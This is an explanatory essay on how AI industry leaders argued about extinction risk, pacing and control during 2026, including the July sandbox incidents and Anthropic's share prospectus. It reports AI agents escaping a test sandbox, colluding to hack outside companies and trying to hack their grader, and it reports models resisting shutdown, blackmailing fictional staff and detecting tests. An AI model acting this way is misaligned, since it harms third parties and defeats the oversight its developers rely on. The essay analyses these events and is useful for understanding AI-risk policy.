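LeCun has "zero concerns" about the break-ins of 2026 either. He told Forlini that OpenAI's agents did what people had asked, and that the "sandboxes" meant to isolate them were "leaky and horribly designed". People who fear loss of control mostly accept this account of the sandboxes. They are worried because the agents pursued their task in a way nobody had authorised, which is how they expect misalignment to look. LeCun also said that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. If so, it's hard to see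 why he trusts the same companies to recognise an unsafe system and decide not to build it.

Most of this dispute is factual, and much of it is about timing. LeCun accepts that machines will eventually outsmart people. The limits of today's language models are therefore a reason to expect this to take longer, but they are little evidence of what will happen afterward.

LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which develops the kind of system he recommends, so he now has a financial interest in persuading investors that language models are a dead end. But he held that view for years before founding the company. According to De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, LeCun worries less about extinction than about regulatory capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals.

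### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Zuckerberg used to reject the danger much as LeCun does. Lovely quotes Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* on a dinner where Zuckerberg, LeCun and two colleagues tried to talk Musk out of his fears. They told him that DeepMind's systems could score points in video games but were useless elsewhere. Musk answered that AI was improving so fast that it might become dangerous before anyone noticed. In 2016 Zuckerberg called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. He pointed out that people built aeroplanes first and worked on flight safety afterwards.

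By 2025 Zuckerberg was promising superintelligence himself. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), he wrote that the rest of the decade would probably decide whether it became "a tool for personal empowerment" or replaced large parts of society. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg shares a confusing vision for AI 'superintelligence'* pointed out that the letter was only 616 words long and never defined superintelligence. He also wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", according to Nolan's *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (2025).

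His main statement is a 6,500-word essay of 10 August 2026, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. In it he no longer calls the fear hysterical, and he includes keeping human control of superintelligence among the "important concerns". But he finds it surprising that AI developers talk so much about doom, and thinks most of them have misunderstood where safety comes from:

1. People disagree about what is good, so no single AI system could be benevolent to everyone.
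2. Whoever controlled the only superintelligence, whether a company, a government or the AI itself, would have power that nobody could check.
3. Competing people and institutions already keep one another in check in democracies and markets.
4. The safest course is therefore to give everyone a superintelligent agent that serves its owner's goals, and to have several labs whose models hold different values.

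He gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He argues similarly that one person with superintelligent hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had those skills, defenders would use them to repair every system. On this view, the most dangerous thing a lab could do is train a powerful model and keep it for itself, even in the name of safety.

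This is a strong argument against entrusting superintelligence to one careful company. Altman and Musk gave much the same reason for founding OpenAI.

However, a courtroom is an unusually favourable example because two lawyers of equal skill oppose each other, whereas an attacker with a virus doesn't face one equal opponent. If three billion people had AI capable of helping to make a deadly virus, and one in a million of them wanted to use one, there would be 3,000 attackers. Even if society had a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one would succeed would still be 95 per cent (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰).

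Zuckerberg answers that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a major disaster, perhaps because there is no money in it. He would restrict physical materials, speed up the approval of cures, and change the strategy "if we begin to see" harmful examples. Platformer objected that he never explains how this would handle a harm "we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. Its columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thought Zuckerberg was trying to turn AI safety from a question about control into one about who holds power.

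Near the end of the essay, Zuckerberg discusses control and identifies the biggest weakness in his theory, which is that a self-improving AI system might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. A lab with 1 per cent of the world's computing power would then have as much effective intelligence as everyone else combined, and wide distribution would no longer keep power balanced. He proposes that Meta and like-minded companies build enough computing power to keep up in self-improvement while devoting most of it to people's own goals. That could work if several labs made the same discovery at about the same time or if the discovery spread quickly, but not if one system got far enough ahead to stop the rest from catching up.

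He also argues that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, companies must "by definition" have solved alignment, because people won't hand sensitive tasks to agents they don't trust. But people could also trust an agent that behaves well in everyday use and badly in rare situations they never see, and Anthropic has found that a model can sometimes detect when someone is testing it.

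AI agents also might not keep one another in check. OpenAI's agents cooperated against the company's rules. They came from one developer, so the episode is a poor test of how agents with different owners and values would behave, but it shows that having many agents isn't enough to prevent this.

These are factual disagreements about attack and defence, how fast AI can improve itself, and whether AI agents would compete or collude. Zuckerberg's case also rests on a value judgement, that people should be free to use powerful tools unless a restriction is "truly required". Someone could accept all his forecasts and still object to letting billions of people take that risk on everyone's behalf. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute disputed Zuckerberg's language of empowerment, calling Meta's path one of "human replacement and disempowerment", according to Fortune (2026). Aguirre wants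 governments to arrange a pause and favours "controllable AI tools" over superintelligence.

Many of Zuckerberg's policies would help Meta. Platformer lists faster approval of data centres, fewer limits on training data, and legal protection for distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. Griffin and Wagner report in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* that Meta released an open model called Muse Glimmer on the day the essay appeared. Meta had spent the previous year moving towards models it could keep to itself and charge for.

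One proposal would limit Zuckerberg's own power. He wrote that he shouldn't decide alone how superintelligence is deployed, and that Meta's independent directors would approve its safety criteria and check each release against them. But shareholders elect those directors, and Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

### Andreessen on the cost of delay

Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, and joined Facebook's board in 2008. He expects at least as much from AI as the people who fear it do. His June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, ranked it with electricity and microchips, and perhaps above them. He called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", arguing that AI is code that people build and control, and that it has no wants because it isn't alive. The objection to LeCun's view based on Russell's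 robot also applies here, since that robot isn't alive either.

Andreessen also complained that the extinction warning is unscientific because nobody has said what would falsify it. His own forecast that AI will save the world is no easier to falsify. No experiment can show in advance that AI will never kill everyone, but researchers can test parts of the argument, such as whether models resist being shut down, and some models have done so in experiments.

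He made his most serious argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, where he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and described deaths that AI could have prevented as a form of murder. If AI leads to cures, and slowing AI delays them, people die who would otherwise have lived.

Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If AI will eventually prevent all of those deaths, and a one-year slowdown delays that by a year, the slowdown would lead to 10 million more deaths. It would save as many lives in expectation if the extra year of safety work lowered the chance of extinction by 0.125 percentage points, because 0.125 per cent of 8 billion people is 10 million. Even if AI would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, a reduction of 0.75 points would be enough to offset the deaths caused by the delay.

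Andreessen's conclusion therefore depends on his view that the risk is close to zero. Even on his generous assumptions about medicine, a year's delay would be justified if the work done in that time could reduce the risk by a full percentage point, though not if it would reduce it by only 0.01 points. A slowdown would also do less harm if it exempted specialised medical AI such as AlphaFold, which is not a general-purpose system.

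The rest of the disagreement is about values, so no evidence could settle it. The calculation counts only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent all future generations. Someone who gives those generations much weight will accept long delays for tiny reductions in risk, unlike someone who thinks we owe more to patients who are already ill.

### Nadella and Suleyman on human control

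Microsoft's two best-known voices on AI accept that people could lose control of it and say they would build only what people can control. According to Lovely, when an interviewer asked Satya Nadella in February 2023 whether AI might mean "lights out for humanity", he called runaway AI "a real problem" and said the answer was "to make sure it never runs away". He wanted to start with uses in which humans are "unquestionably" in charge. Four months later he told *Wired* that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, even quickly, because it would mean abundance for 8 billion people.

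The two answers are consistent only if people can control AI, and Nadella did not explain how to make sure that it never runs away. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the law would hold AI back, since nobody can deploy such systems unless a person is responsible for what they do. His argument is close to Huang's and has the same weakness, because the harm could be too large for anyone to pay for.

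Mustafa Suleyman, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, now runs Microsoft AI. In November 2025 he set up a team to build what he calls humanist superintelligence, meaning very capable AI that stays within limits and serves people. He has since defended other companies' warnings, telling CNBC they were neither "over-alarmist" nor "self-interested", Financial Express reported. He also said "regulation is not a nasty, dangerous word".

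Suleyman thinks controlling something more intelligent than all of humanity would be harder than anything people have tried. In an essay quoted by TimesLIVE, he wrote that control "may well be impossible" if the system also believed it was conscious and had rights. He wants AI companies to remove all speculation about consciousness from their training documents and criticises Anthropic for telling Claude that questions about its moral status are "deeply uncertain".

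Anthropic's defenders can reply that a model trained on human writing will come across the idea of machine consciousness anyway, and that training it to deny any inner life might only teach it to hide what it has learned. Researchers could test that, but it would be much harder to establish whether a model has interests that matter morally. If it did, people would have to decide how to weigh those interests against human safety.

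Requiring human control is stricter than anything Huang or Andreessen proposes, but the requirement applies only to Microsoft. A rival willing to take more risk could overtake Microsoft, which is why Amodei and Altman want the whole industry to coordinate. Microsoft also bought shares in Anthropic's private sale, so it can profit from powerful AI that it doesn't control.

### Do Chinese company leaders discuss extinction?

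Commentators sometimes claim that the heads of Chinese AI companies don't talk about extinction, and this is largely true of their best-known speeches and interviews. The leaders differ a good deal in what they do say.

When Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, appeared with Musk in Shanghai in August 2019, Musk warned that people underestimate AI, while Ma said he didn't consider it a threat. Alibaba's current chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects far more from the technology than Ma did. In a speech in September 2025, he called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the real goal, and described a final stage in which AI improves itself. He predicted that AI would help to cure diseases, provide clean energy and make interstellar travel possible. His tone was optimistic throughout, and he treated self-improvement as a milestone, whereas Amodei and Altman also see it as a danger.

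Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public. In two long interviews with the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, in 2023 and 2024, he discussed curiosity, open-source research and his expectation of seeing AGI in his lifetime, but not human extinction. The company's gloomiest public remarks came from Chen Deli, a senior researcher. Speaking about jobs at a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, he said AI might take over most human work within 10 to 20 years and that technology companies should warn the public.

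In September 2026, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, explained the difference by suggesting that American companies with "massive computing power" may perceive risks that Chinese developers can't, because their own models aren't advanced enough. He said Chinese companies should therefore keep building more powerful models while balancing innovation against risk, TimesLIVE reported. Huawei makes AI chips, so it benefits if they do. Xu did not deny the danger, and if dangers become visible only in the most advanced models, his argument gives Chinese developers a reason to take the American warnings seriously before they build such models.

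The claim does not hold for the whole Chinese industry. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, signed the 2023 extinction statement, though by then he worked at Tsinghua University. In 2024, the Beijing lab Zhipu AI joined OpenAI, Google and others in promising to define the level of severe risk at which they would stop developing a model. Censorship probably does not fully explain the others' silence, because a Chinese government committee's safety framework, published in September 2024, lists the possibility that AI will seek power and try to take control from humans. Company heads may disagree with that warning or see no benefit in repeating it while the government wants them to catch up with the United States.

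## The warnings of July to November 2026

In July 2026 two leading labs disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into real companies during tests. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that some of its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations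 during tests it had set up wrongly. The damage was small, but the OpenAI agents behaved much as Altman had predicted in 2015, doing harm without malice because it helped them reach a goal.

### A letter from inside the labs

Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", Axios reported, and later told a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. By then many of his employees had joined staff at other labs in asking the US government to help build tools for a verifiable slowdown, in case one became necessary. They made the request in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July that Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* describes as a single sentence.

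SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 a few days later. Amodei signed, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his predecessor, Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the lab Safe Superintelligence. Staff at Inherent also signed. The start-up had raised $50 million to work on self-improving AI, the technology that most worried the letter's supporters.

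Few people at the leading labs had signed the pause letter of 2023. The new letter was easier to sign because signers were asking for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown. OpenAI endorsed it as a company. It said in a statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that AI might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. OpenAI can therefore argue at any time that the day hasn't come.

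Axios compared the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs each choose whether to race or slow down. If both slow down, each gets an outcome worth 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever its rival does, each lab does better by racing (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. The signatories are interested in verification because if each lab could check what the other was doing, it could offer to slow down for only as long as its rival did.

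The example assumes that the race is worth winning. A lab chief who thought the winner would probably lose control of its AI would value winning much less, and would have a reason to slow down even if nobody else did.

### Pachocki's "An Alien Mind"

In an essay published on OpenAI's website on 6 September, Pachocki recalled a night in mid-2023 when early results persuaded him that people would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves in our lifetime". Three years later, internal results led him to strongly expect that progress could continue at the same speed into recursive self-improvement, and he worried that nobody was prepared for the consequences.

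Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*, quotes much of the essay. Its argument has four main steps:

1. AI doesn't need to match people at everything to become dangerous. It only needs to surpass them at enough things, and as it does so, people find it harder to tell how capable it is.
2. Alignment has two parts. *Goal alignment* means that a system tries to accomplish the goal people give it. *Value alignment* means that it tries to do the right thing by human standards, including in situations its training didn't cover.
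3. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning that its models write out as they work, and this method is becoming less effective.
4. People can speed up work on alignment, slow the growth of capabilities, or both. Pachocki wanted both.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face illustrate the gap between the two kinds of alignment, because they pursued their goal with great determination by means nobody wanted. On the third step, Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Brockman later explained that advanced models may do more of their computation without writing it down.

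Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate* reported that Pachocki believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He also warned of an extreme concentration of power if a few people with powerful computers could do work that once took thousands of experts. He said OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own where necessary, but that this wouldn't be enough without international coordination. The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* quoted his hope that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established".

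His warning is better evidence than most, since he had seen internal results and was writing about his own employer's main activity. But outsiders can't check those results, and he didn't specify how long he meant by "for much longer". OpenAI had started to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, three days earlier.

The company was also reporting progress towards what he feared. OpenAI said that its agents now did three days' work for every day its human researchers worked (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). If a day of an agent's work were as useful as a day of a researcher's, the company would get four times as much research done as it would from its researchers alone. The real gain is probably much smaller, since people still chose what to study, and an agent can spend days on work that a good researcher would have skipped.

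One passage in the essay weakens the common claim that nobody can steer AI progress. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics in particular, but gave this a low priority because it considered recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research urgent. Mowshowitz would have preferred AI that is better at mathematics or medicine and worse at improving itself. Pachocki's defence, which he and Altman also gave in June, is that people will need AI's help to solve alignment.

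### Coxon and Hubinger

Two days after Pachocki's essay, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Jacob Coxon was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry because he feared that labs were racing to build self-improving systems nobody could control. Parekh quotes his estimate that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", meaning the end of 2027. Coxon's better-known remark, that his colleagues believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, gave a date three years later. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in Anthropic had vested. If so, his warning probably cost him a lot of money, unlike almost any other statement in this debate.

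Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who stayed at Anthropic, put the risk at more than 10 per cent within the decade. That is roughly 2.5 per cent a year if he meant by the end of 2030, or about 1 per cent a year if he meant the next ten years. Either rate is many times higher than the one implied by the 2023 AI Impacts survey, whose median estimate was 5 per cent within a century.

Coxon's post reached people who had ignored years of talk about extinction. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* podcast, the writer Jasmine Sun said the singers Sheryl Crow and Maggie Rogers had posted about it. She thought public anger about data centres had merged with fear of misaligned agents. She said people on the left who had suspected AI risk was a marketing tactic were now taking it seriously, and she gave much of the credit to Bernie Sanders.

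### Why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down

In January Amodei had called a substantial slowdown untenable, but on 12 September he called for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He began with the benefits, predicting that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and mentioned that he had survived an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He then gave two reasons for changing his mind.

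The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* (2026) cites Anthropic's own measurements that by June Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company accepted, and that in November the company was producing new versions of its models at twice its historical rate. The second figure supports Amodei's claim better, because AI could write most of a company's code without making its research any faster.

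His second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He described OpenAI's agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars and would keep growing if AI became more powerful without better guardrails. Less serious incidents had happened at other labs, so he thought every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it.

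The period he named, March to September 2027, is unusually specific for this debate, but he was describing a worry about what a swarm *could* do and gave no probability. If no such botnet appears by then, he could reasonably say that better safeguards prevented it. Evaluators could test part of the claim sooner by measuring how much of a simulated internet a group of agents can take over. A botnet would fall far short of human extinction, so someone who agrees with LeCun about extinction could still share this fear.

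### The three steps

Amodei said pacing means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He stressed that it doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

| Step | Who must act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each frontier company | Give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to check safety practices, report incidents and help assess models and training |
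| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies, with government support | Agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress |
| Global coordination | The US and other democracies, with authoritarian governments | Coordinate as far as possible, given the difficulty of verifying compliance |

Anthropic committed to taking the first step immediately and on its own. Amodei compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But bank supervisors have legal powers, while METR, the nonprofit he gave as an example of an evaluator, needs a company's permission to enter. Until a law requires companies to grant access, a company that dislikes an evaluator's findings could shut the evaluator out, though people would notice.

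The second step may need an exemption from competition law, and it requires a way to measure speed. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued on ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. A limit on computing power would be easier to check than a limit on capabilities, but a company that found a more efficient training method could build more capable models without exceeding it.

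According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argued that companies should set standards voluntarily without waiting for legislation, and that embedded evaluators would make those standards easier to trust. In the same essay, he wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop Chinese companies from stealing or copying American models.

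### What would an extra year or two buy?

Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because labs wouldn't have known what to do with the time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, and he compared studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believed that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. The Indian Express lists the uses he had in mind:

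- running the labs more carefully, which he called "operational excellence"
- aligning models with human values
- interpretability, the science of understanding what happens inside a model
- testing and evaluating models for longer

Citizens would also have more time to decide how they want people to use the technology.

If AI models would reach critical capabilities in two years at the present speed of progress, companies would have to cut that speed by a third to gain one year, and by half to gain two. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his comparison, Amodei proposes slowing to about 50 km/h, but Häggström said the driver needs to stop the car. On the same two-year assumption, slowing from 90 to 50 km/h would gain about 19 months, which is within Amodei's range.

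On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would require risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. As a first small step, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on improving future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that he should have said 85 km/h instead of 50. That would gain about six weeks. Even if every wait delayed research by the full 14 days, Anthropic would have to train 26 frontier models to gain a year, and the real delay would be shorter because its older models could continue the research. Amodei called the wait an experiment, and it may be more useful as practice in obeying a speed limit than as a way to gain time.

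Amodei and Lifland disagree more deeply about how long alignment will take. Amodei wrote in Part 2 that the right choices could make the risks "very small", that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay a step in the right direction, but his group, the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. If Lifland is right, the US can't gain enough time by slowing down on its own, and Amodei's third and hardest step becomes the most important. Lifland's group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate.

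Amodei's plan also assumes that an American lead is worth protecting. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead concerns, how large it must be and how it would turn into military domination. He also sees a contradiction, because Amodei's own warnings imply that there is little reason to assume that an AI powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances would stay under the control of the country that built it.

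### Who agreed to what

Amodei quickly won support from three of his best-known rivals, though they committed themselves to very little.

| Person | What he endorsed | What he committed to |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | "We need to pace the frontier" | Independent evaluators with employee-level access at OpenAI |
| Musk | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
| Hassabis | The proposal in general | No known commitment |

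Altman added that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither he nor Musk had endorsed Amodei's whole plan. Musk's three words could refer to any part of it. The newsletter writer Alberto reported Hassabis's support in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Hassabis had handed over daily control of Google DeepMind a month earlier, so he could no longer commit the lab on his own authority. Huang and Zuckerberg rejected the case for an industry-wide slowdown.

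A coordinated slowdown could suit the leading companies, because if every company slowed down equally, they would stay ahead and could spend less on keeping their position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure drives a race to the bottom, and called the status quo a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. But he noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he objected to letting the industry police itself. Amodei may still be sincere, but his support for a coordinated slowdown is weaker evidence of fear than a costly slowdown by Anthropic alone would be.

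### Washington's response

Two of Amodei's three steps depended on governments, and the US government, the most important one, refused. President Trump dismissed the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. Altman answered that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. In mid-September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. He also called the whole thing a conspiracy, according to the introduction to ChinaTalk's podcast. China's state-run *Global Times* objected for a different reason, describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American hegemony.

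On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on the dangers of AI, according to the Associated Press. The audience included the United States and China, the two governments on which Amodei's third step depends. Both are permanent members and can veto the council's resolutions. As executives, Altman and Amodei could only ask for an agreement.

Late that month, more than 20 researchers published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve one another so fast that people can't keep up. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported that, according to some tentative extrapolations in the paper, AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Such forecasts depend heavily on the assumed rate of progress. Going from tasks that take a person a day to tasks that take three months requires doubling the length about six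 times, which would take two years at four months per doubling and four years at eight. The trend could also break, because a long project involves more than a series of short tasks. For example, researchers have to notice halfway through if they are studying the wrong question.

The administration took two smaller steps. After a state visit by President Xi Jinping, it announced a channel for the US and China to report AI incidents to each other, which Amodei welcomed. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to police themselves, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

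Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. An outside auditor is similar, but one who visits once a year would see much less than an evaluator who works in the building. None of the three measures limits how fast a company may improve its models, and Trump vowed on the day of the signing never to "stifle" AI. Nvidia and Meta, whose chiefs think the talk of doom is misguided, could sign the accord as easily as Anthropic.

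### Giving up control or losing it

In November the argument turned to whether people would keep control of society's future. On 18 November Altman said that people should not willingly let AI decide humanity's direction, however capable it became, EconoTimes reported. He and Brockman strongly opposed even a gradual handover, and he wanted companies to guard against both accidental and deliberate transfers of control, according to Business Today. He also said it would be "very bad" if the world and the AI companies treated the next four years like the last four.

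Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, worried less about consent than about people's ability to steer AI. In an essay of 22 November, he argued that AI systems could outpace that ability once they create their successors without human help. Musk endorsed the warning, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, praised it. Meta had spent the summer arguing that the greater danger was one company controlling superintelligence. Wang's warning applies even if companies distribute AI widely, because owning an AI gives people no control over it if they can't steer it.

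On 25 November Axios reported that leading AI executives, without naming Anthropic, had objected to an idea supposedly widespread among its staff, that people should let superintelligent AI make some decisions for them. Amodei answered the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He called the claim absurd and said that turning governance over to AI was a terrible idea. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always promised faster or better decisions than democracy can make. He argued that even if they were right, people should not give up legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency, and that the same argument applied "word for word" to government by AI.

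This is an argument about values, so better AI wouldn't weaken it. Someone who believes people have a right to govern themselves will object to rule by a machine, however wise it is.

Amodei was happy for AI to do specific tasks alone, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish, but he distinguished these from government. The boundary is less clear in other cases. A health minister who always accepts an AI system's advice on which drugs to fund still signs the order, but after a few years may no longer be able to judge the advice. Control would then have passed to the AI without anyone deciding to hand it over, which is roughly the accidental transfer that Altman described.

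The distinction helps even less with Wang's worry. The next generation of AI is software, and building it looks like a bounded task that a company could delegate from start to finish. If Wang is right, people could make every political decision themselves and still lose control by delegating that one task. Amodei's proposed speed limits on recursive self-improvement address this danger more directly than his post did.

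Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft thought enforceable rules mattered more than guessing when superintelligence would arrive. Microsoft was drafting a code that would forbid AI systems from resisting shutdown, pursuing unauthorised aims or behaving differently when they detect that they are being tested. Gary Marcus supported democratic oversight but pointed out that ordinary people already have little say in which potentially dangerous AI products companies release.

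## Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale, in which it warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Amodei had given similar warnings in essays and interviews for years, but investors can sue over a prospectus more easily than over an essay.

### Why companies list remote dangers

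Under the US Securities Act of 1933, a company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. The prospectus makes up most of that statement. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft, and reporters saw a draft in September.

The SEC requires companies to discuss the material factors that make their shares risky. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For events that may never happen, US courts weigh the probability against the size of the effect, so a very unlikely disaster can be material if it would be bad enough.

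If the registration statement is false about something material, or leaves out something investors needed to know, people who bought the shares can sue. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, and the company can't defend itself by showing that it was careful. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares can use that defence, but only if they investigated properly.

Buyers can recover roughly the amount by which the shares have fallen below the offer price, unless the company proves that something else caused the fall. Anthropic later sold 980 million shares at $83. A lawyer could have written a paragraph about a known danger in a few hours. If Anthropic had left that danger out, and the shares fell to $53 when it came to light, buyers could claim up to $29.4 billion.

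Warnings also help protect a company from lawsuits over optimistic forecasts in its prospectus. Courts often dismiss claims over a forecast that turned out wrong if the company included specific warnings with it. Companies selling shares for the first time particularly need this protection because Congress excluded them from a 1995 law that shields many forecasts.

Such an extinction warning reveals little about what executives believe. Suppose lawyers would include one 95 per cent of the time if the executives put the risk at one in ten, and 80 per cent of the time if they put it at one in a thousand. A reader who first thought the two beliefs equally likely would, after seeing the warning, raise the probability that the executives held the more worried view only from 50 to 54 per cent. The percentages are invented, but the shift will be small whenever both kinds of executive would approve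 the same text.

### The existential risk passage

Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report, counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing. The existential warning takes up very little of that. It concerns advanced AI that companies develop or operate without enough safeguards and oversight, especially if people misuse, copy or weaponize it, or let it act with a lot of autonomy.

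The last of these conditions excludes less than it seems to, because Anthropic sells agents that work for long periods without supervision and expects them to become more autonomous.

According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, Anthropic also wrote that the concerns had come from "within our organization" and from researchers, regulators, policymakers and others in the industry. That statement is true whatever the size of the risk, so Anthropic can defend it without defending any view about extinction.

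Journalists and AI safety writers reacted differently to the passage. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called its risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that Anthropic had mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Both reactions are reasonable, because the warning is extreme for a prospectus but mild for a company whose chief executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent.

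Before the filing, the website The State of AI predicted that Anthropic's lawyers would describe the risk of catastrophe as a risk of regulation, damaged reputation and liability, and they largely did. For example, Anthropic told investors that a serious accident at any AI company could cause a public backlash and sweeping new rules, even if Anthropic's own models had done no harm.

### Shutdown, evaluation and insurance

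Other passages are more informative because they describe problems Anthropic already has. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's warning that models could "resist shutdown" and resort to "blackmail" to keep running. IBTimes UK reported that the warning was about future systems, not a claim that Claude behaves this way now, while Mills reported that Anthropic admitted to such behaviour in its own models. Mills's version fits Amodei's January account of experiments in which Claude blackmailed fictional employees, though a staged test doesn't show how Claude behaves with customers.

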